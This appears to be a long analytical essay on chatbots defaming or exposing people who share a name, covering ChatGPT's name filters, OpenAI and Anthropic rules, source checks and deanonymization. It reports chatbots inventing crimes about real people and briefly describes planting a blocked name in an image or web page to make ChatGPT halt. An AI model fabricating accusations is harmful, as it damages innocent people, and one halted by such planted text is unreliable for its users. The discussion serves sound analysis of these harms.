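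The nurse lives in Leeds, however, and would more naturally sue in England. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (November 2025) reported that no UK court had yet given judgment in a defamation claim over AI-generated content. She would have one year from publication to sue and would have to show serious harm to her reputation. Losing a job would be good evidence of that. *Hulton* and *Newstead* would help her show that the output was about her, even if the model had made up the name or had taken every statement from the solicitor's life. The developer would presumably reply that judges made those rules for newspapers, which print a limited number of names and can check them. But a newspaper may never have heard of a real Artemus Jones, whereas a company whose system generates ordinary English names for millions of users knows that many of those names will belong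 to real people.

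## Rules for handling named and unnamed people

OpenAI apparently stopped ChatGPT from defaming one man again by blocking it from writing his name, two years before the first judgment in a defamation suit over a chatbot's output. Few people knew about such blocks until late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer".

### Filters on names

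Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A separate filter in ChatGPT checked the output and ended the chat when one of the names appeared. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface had no trouble with these names, so the block was not in the models.

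Hood is the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of bribery. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him, and Ars Technica's reporters first ran into the block on his name in mid-2023. The block went much further than the agreement, since it also kept ChatGPT from saying that Hood was the whistleblower.

The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT made up about him, but he told 404 Media that he had not filed a lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to make OpenAI delete one's data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that the company handled his request by blocking his name. Techdirt also considers Ars Technica's explanation of the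 blocks speculative. Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, was not on the list. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted that block within about a week.

A filter of this kind compares only spellings, and on any theory of names, different people can share a spelling. In an example from Ars Technica, ChatGPT would have refused to sort a teacher's class list because it included a pupil called David Mayer. The filter can also fail to block the person it is meant for. Some users suspected that the block was meant for the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who said he had never asked for it. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would freely discuss "David de Rothschild" and crashed only when it wrote "David Mayer".

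We can measure both faults in a constructed example. Suppose the dental nurse complains and the company blocks "Edith Marlowe". In a month, ChatGPT would have given 1,000 answers containing that name, 40 of them about the nurse, and another 10 answers that describe her without naming her. Then

share of blocked answers that are about her = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

share of answers about her that the filter blocks = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

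Adding "Edie Marlowe" and "E. Marlowe" to the filter might raise the second figure, but it would also block more answers about other women.

Outsiders can exploit such a filter too. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, added "David Mayer" in barely legible letters to a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could likewise keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

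In March 2026, OpenAI argued that fairness requires people to understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it is". Turley did not know why his name ended conversations. A user who saw only the error message might well have suspected him of having something to hide.

### What the published rules cover

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids them to give out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online" (OpenAI, 2025). Neither users nor developers can override this rule. What counts as private depends partly on context. A model may list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, but it may not collect the home addresses of a company's employees. If a user uploads an alumni directory, the model may turn it into a table of names and phone numbers,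 because the user already has them. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* do not concern privacy.

Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. When it published a new "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026, a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. The constitution lists individual privacy and the right to access information among the values Claude has to weigh. Anthropic does not want Claude to help anyone "make defamatory claims about real people". It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests. By that standard, inventing a crime for Edith Marlowe in reply to a neutral question is worse than writing one into a story at a user's request.

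Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a separate document, limits what users may do. OpenAI also had special rules for its video service, Sora. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates the note containing those rules to 23 March 2026. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Rules | Private people | Public figures | Faces and likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
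| Model Spec | No private or sensitive information | Generally public information that is unlikely to cause harm | A "hard line" against sexual deepfakes |
| Usage Policy | No collecting of private information, such as health data, without permission | No misleading impersonation of anyone, but clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction are allowed | No tracking of people by facial recognition without their consent |
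| Sora | Photographs only if the uploader attests that the people in them consent | Measures to block most depictions | People control their own recorded likeness and can withdraw it |

The Model Spec protects public figures less than private people, but Sora let users animate a photograph of a friend more easily than one of a film star. One likely reason is that a company can keep a list of famous names and faces, but it cannot recognise a private person without a database of everybody's face. For private people, OpenAI therefore relied on the word of whoever uploaded the photograph.

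The same problem limits OpenAI's newer image services. In April 2026, OpenAI described checks on the user's request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, keeps the same basic approach. A check on the finished image could catch nudity or a president's face, but it could not catch a chance likeness to the nurse unless the company compared every generated face with hers, which would be facial recognition.

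Even for famous people, it can be unclear whom a rule covers. After users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that estates could ask it not to use a likeness. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had not explained who would count as a public or historical figure. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about an image launch, mentions the unclear boundaries between news, satire and the interests of the person in the picture. It also argues that people rarely count the good uses that a strict rule prevents.

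Published rules are weak evidence of how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure how well models follow the spec.

The rules also rarely address which person the information is about, a gap that matters more for the nurse. They mostly concern whether the information is private or what a user wants it for. A solicitor's loss of her licence is usually public, so a privacy rule would not stop a model from attributing it to the wrong Edith Marlowe.

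### Asking which person the user means

After OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", ChatGPT responded to a question about him by saying that the name "could refer to several individuals" and asking for more details, Entrepreneur reported. The chain picture supports asking, because the user's question already refers to one David Mayer and the user is best placed to say which.

Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it also lists needless questions among the signs of excessive caution. One can state the trade-off as a formula. Let q be the probability that the user means someone other than the model's best guess, H the harm done by an answer about the wrong person, and c the cost of asking. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

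qH > c

The model needn't ask whom the user means by "Napoleon", because q is close to zero, or when the question is about Edith Marlowe's hobbies, because H is small. But if the answer would mention theft from clients and H is 1,000 times as large as c, the model should ask even if it is 99% sure whom the user means, because qH is then 0.01 × 1,000c, or 10 times c. Asking inconveniences the user and the company, whereas most of the harm from a wrong guess falls on the nurse. A developer who trains a chatbot only on users' ratings will therefore probably make it ask too rarely.

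Asking has other drawbacks. Someone who has received a letter for Edith Marlowe by mistake may know only an address, and a user who knows more will type details about the nurse into a company's system. The question can also introduce the accusation it is supposed to keep away from the nurse, as "Do you mean the solicitor who lost her licence?" does. It is safer to ask an open question, such as "Which Edith Marlowe do you mean?"

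There is little evidence that asking the user which person they mean works. One reply about David Mayer shows only that ChatGPT could ask. A weak model might also ignore the user's clarification, just as Llama 2 often ignored page titles that distinguished namesakes.

### Checking that a source is about the same person

According to the Model Spec, models should use citations "when possible" to validate personal data. A citation helps only if the source supports the claim and is about the right person. According to the two men's complaints, the links under Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle and Google's overviews of Jimmy Keene did not meet both conditions.

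Evans's theory best supports the stricter check because it makes reference depend on which person each piece of information came from. In the constructed answer with ten claims, the check would remove the seven that came from the solicitor's life and the one about the memoir, which has no source. That would leave only the nurse's town and job, which the user supplied, but a nearly empty answer is the right result here.

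To find out whether a page is about the user's Edith Marlowe, a program has to compare details such as age and town. This looks like the cluster theory, but the details have a different function. They are evidence of which woman the writer meant, and they do not make the page about her. Their strength depends on how common the name is. Suppose N people have the name, the page is equally likely to be about any of them, and a randomly chosen bearer has probability p of matching the details. If the user's Edith Marlowe matches them, then

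probability that the page is about her = 1 ÷ (1 + (N − 1)p)

If 1 in 100 bearers of a name live in the stated town and 1 in 40 are the stated age, p is 1 in 4,000. With 50 bearers, the probability is about 99%. With 1,000, which may be closer to the number of David Mayers, it is only 80%. The formula assumes that age and town are independent and that the page is correct about both. Even a name, an age and a district can fit two people, as they did with Harold Newstead the barman and Harold Newstead the hairdresser.

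A strict check also keeps true reports of misconduct from the public, because local news reports often give too few details about the people they name to allow a close match. The benefit is easier to estimate. In Chiang and Lee's test, about 6% of ChatGPT's claims had support in the sources but not for the right person, and a check that ignored identity would have passed them.

### When the name is unfamiliar

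If a chatbot has no source about the nurse Edith Marlowe, it should say so. If Kripke is right that ignorance does not prevent reference, "I have no reliable information about Edith Marlowe" can be a true statement about the nurse, while "There is no such person" would be false. A cluster theorist might be tempted by the second reply, because on that theory a name with no associated descriptions has no referent.

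A question can also contain an accusation. If a user asks why Edith Marlowe lost her licence, a model that replies "I don't know why she lost it" still implies that she did. OpenAI says the August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A good reply would be that the model has found no evidence that this Edith Marlowe ever held or lost such a licence.

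Experiments on familiarity signals show that models have some ability to decline to answer, but a name can be familiar even when the model has no information about the person in question. A dental nurse called Michael Jordan would pass a familiarity test because the basketball player is famous. Designers would do better to test whether the model has information about the particular person, which again requires the check on sources.

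Refusals should cover facts about the person, not every task that involves the name. A chatbot that knows nothing about Edith Marlowe can still put her on a rota or correct the spelling in her job application. Anthropic says in its constitution that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and excessive caution can also harm businesses. After the Munich ruling against Google, Manic (2026) argued in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that liability makes answer engines cautious and that they stop naming ambiguous businesses. A small firm that shares its name with a fraudulent one could then lose customers because chatbots never mention it.

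### Removing data about one person

A name filter is a poor way to honour the rights that data protection law gives to individuals. If Techdirt is right about Scorza, he asked OpenAI to delete its data about him, and OpenAI instead blocked output about everyone with his name.

To remove data by person, a company would first have to use details beyond the name to establish which Edith Marlowe is complaining. It would then look for claims about her in the documents its search program uses, in stored conversations and in the model's typical answers, and correct or suppress the false ones. Finally, it would check that questions about the nurse, with and without her name, no longer produce the false claims. It would also check that questions about other Edith Marlowes get the same answers as before, a test the name filter fails completely.

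The causal theories are a better guide to this search than the cluster theory. A program that looked for text fitting the nurse would find mentions of her job, her town and her grey dog. It would miss the theft and the lost licence, because they don't fit her, and those are the claims she wants the company to remove. The program has to look instead for text that somebody wrote, or a model produced, in answer to a question about her.

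Removal by person requires the company to store the nurse's town or date of birth to tell her apart from her namesakes, so it ends up holding more information about someone who wanted it to hold less. But the practice protects the public interest better than blocking a name. The solicitor's future clients have a reason to know that she took money, and a block on "Edith Marlowe" would hide her record because of another woman's complaint. If the solicitor asks for removal, the company can weigh her request separately. A correction is often better than silence, since someone who has heard that Hood took bribes, for example, needs to learn that he exposed them.

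OpenAI's Sora let people record their own likeness as a "character", decide who could use it, and revoke access at any time. This is feasible because each character belongs to one known person. A language model has no such entry for the nurse, so companies can more easily correct search results and finished answers about a particular person than the model's weights. There is little public evidence that any company makes such corrections well for private people.

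### People without names

Leaving out a name doesn't always protect the person. Donnellan's distinction between talking about whoever fits a description and talking about someone in particular helps show what a model should do instead.

The first case is a description that only one person fits. In an example from the Model Spec, a user in Toronto asks for the phone number of "my mayor" and then explains that they meant her personal mobile number. The model should answer the first request and decline the second. The office number belongs to whoever is mayor and will pass to her successor, while the mobile number belongs to one particular woman. Donnellan's distinction explains the example well, though OpenAI does not mention him.

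A model can harm a private person by attaching their name to a description that may fit nobody. Suppose a user has heard a rumour and asks, "Who is the dental nurse on Mill Lane who steals from patients?" The user has no one in mind. If the clinic on Mill Lane has only one nurse, Edith Marlowe, and the model names her, it turns the rumour into an accusation against her. The model should not name anyone unless a source about that person supports the claim of theft.

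Even without a name, a few ordinary details can be enough to identify someone. Leeds has roughly 800,000 residents. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 is a dental nurse, that 1 in 100 of those has a grey dog, and that 1 in 20 has a broken nose. If these traits are independent, the expected number of residents with all three is

800,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.4

So if Marlowe has all three, she is probably the only person who does. Removing her name from a text that contains them would not hide her identity from anyone who knows her.

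A user who writes "my neighbour" usually has a particular person in mind, whom the model cannot identify. Under Donnellan's account, the phrase can refer to that person even if it is slightly wrong, for example because he is only the neighbour's lodger. The model can explain the rules on noise without his name, and asking for it would only create a record about him. The model also should not treat the user's account as established fact. It can say "If he is doing this, it may be harassment" instead of "He is harassing you". This helps the user just as much without endorsing an accusation from one side of a quarrel.

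A model that refused to discuss unnamed people would fail users who need advice about violent partners or dishonest employers. The Model Spec instead prohibits certain purposes. A model may sympathise with a user whose coworker types slowly, but it must not write a letter that exploits "my neighbor John's insecurities" to change his vote. The letter would reach John even though he is effectively anonymous to the model.

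A fictional character can also be recognisable, like the thieving nurse "Dora Finch", who has Marlowe's life under another name. Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed fiction. Readers who are told that the thefts are invented can still recognise Marlowe, and some may suspect that the thefts are real. If the user wants a story and has no particular interest in Marlowe, the model can change the clinic, the dog and the family as well as the name. A composite of several nurses is safer still, provided that no single nurse supplies most of the distinctive details.

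A person can be recognizable in an image that doesn't show their face. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) discusses a man who sued the rapper Cardi B because an album cover showed his back tattoo on a model whose face was hidden. The court let the jury decide whether he was sufficiently identifiable. The paper concludes that a consensus of viewers defines likeness, and that most of its harms arise when someone distributes a picture, since the person who generated it knows it is artificial. The same is presumably true of stories. A story about a cruel mother harms nobody while it stays in the user's private journal, but it might if it is published. It's often unclear from the conversation whether the user intends to publish, so a strict rule would prevent a good deal of honest memoir and satire.

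The hardest case is an anonymous author. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and colleagues, showed that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, reports that models could also identify people, correctly matching up to 68% of pseudonymous profiles while keeping 90% of their matches correct. The best older method matched almost none at that precision.

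For 1,000 profiles, those figures mean about 680 correct matches and 76 wrong ones. The correct matches expose people who had relied on a pseudonym, while the wrong ones attribute posts to people who did not write them, as in the nurse's case. An employer who trusts the system could not tell which matches were wrong.

Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids users to unmask anonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. This wording does not rule out helping a reporter find out who runs a network of fake accounts. But a model can rarely verify a user's purpose, and naming the wrong person causes harm whatever the purpose. By default, a model should therefore treat "the author of this post" as an attributive description in Donnellan's sense. It can discuss whether the author knows chemistry or sounds distressed without identifying the author.

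The same default is appropriate for photographs of strangers. A model can describe a photograph without naming the woman in it. If a caption gives her name, the model can repeat it, because someone else has identified her and a reader can check the identification. If the system matched her face to other pictures, it would be making a new identification. This default has a drawback for blind users, who may want to know which of their friends are in a picture, but friends could agree in advance to let a system recognise them.

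### An order of questions

These practices work best in a certain order, since there is no point in checking sources before it is clear whom the user means. A model, or the people who design one, could go through five questions:

1. Does the task need any facts about a real person?
2. Whom does the user mean, and does the conversation settle it?
3. What source supports each claim, and is it about the same person?
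4. Whom would a reader who saw only the answer take it to be about?
5. If the answer is wrong, or reveals an identity, whom could it harm, and is there a public interest that justifies the risk?

Suppose a user asks a model, "Who is Edith Marlowe, the dental nurse in Leeds?" The question is about a real person, and the town and job do much to identify her. A search finds only a page about a solicitor of the same name in Cardiff who was accused of theft. Nothing on the page connects the solicitor with Leeds or dentistry, so the model must not present any of its claims as facts about the nurse. A reader who saw the name beside the accusation would probably blame the nurse, and she could lose a job. The model should reply that it has found no reliable information about the dental nurse. It could add that other people have the same name, without repeating the accusation.

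Suppose a clinic manager pastes in an anonymous post about broken sterilising equipment and asks the model which of six employees wrote it. The manager means whoever wrote the post, and nothing in the conversation identifies that person. The only evidence is a resemblance in style and a mention of a grey dog. Anyone who saw a name in the answer would take it as an accusation, and the person named could be dismissed, whether or not they wrote the post. The public has an interest in safe equipment, but the manager can repair it without knowing who complained. The model should decline to name anyone and offer to help with the repairs. If the post had contained a threat to kill a colleague, the fifth question might have a different answer, though the police would still be better placed than a chatbot to find the writer.

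A serious objection to the third question is that it assumes a model can tell whether a source is about the same person, which was the original problem. A solicitor who lost her licence in 2014 could have moved to Leeds and trained as a dental nurse. If the two Edith Marlowes are one woman, the cautious answer leaves out something her employer might reasonably want to know. Because the procedure favours silence whenever the evidence is weak, it also benefits people who have left a bad record behind in another town.

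This objection is right about the drawback, but it does not justify including the solicitor's story in the answer. A shared name is weak evidence that two people are the same person, and the employer has better ways to check. Dental nurses in the UK must register with the General Dental Council, which gives each of them a unique number. The employer can also ask Marlowe whether she was ever a solicitor. She can correct a mistake only if she knows about it. For certain high-risk decisions, Anthropic requires its users to tell the person affected that they used AI, but this would not tell her what the AI had produced about her.
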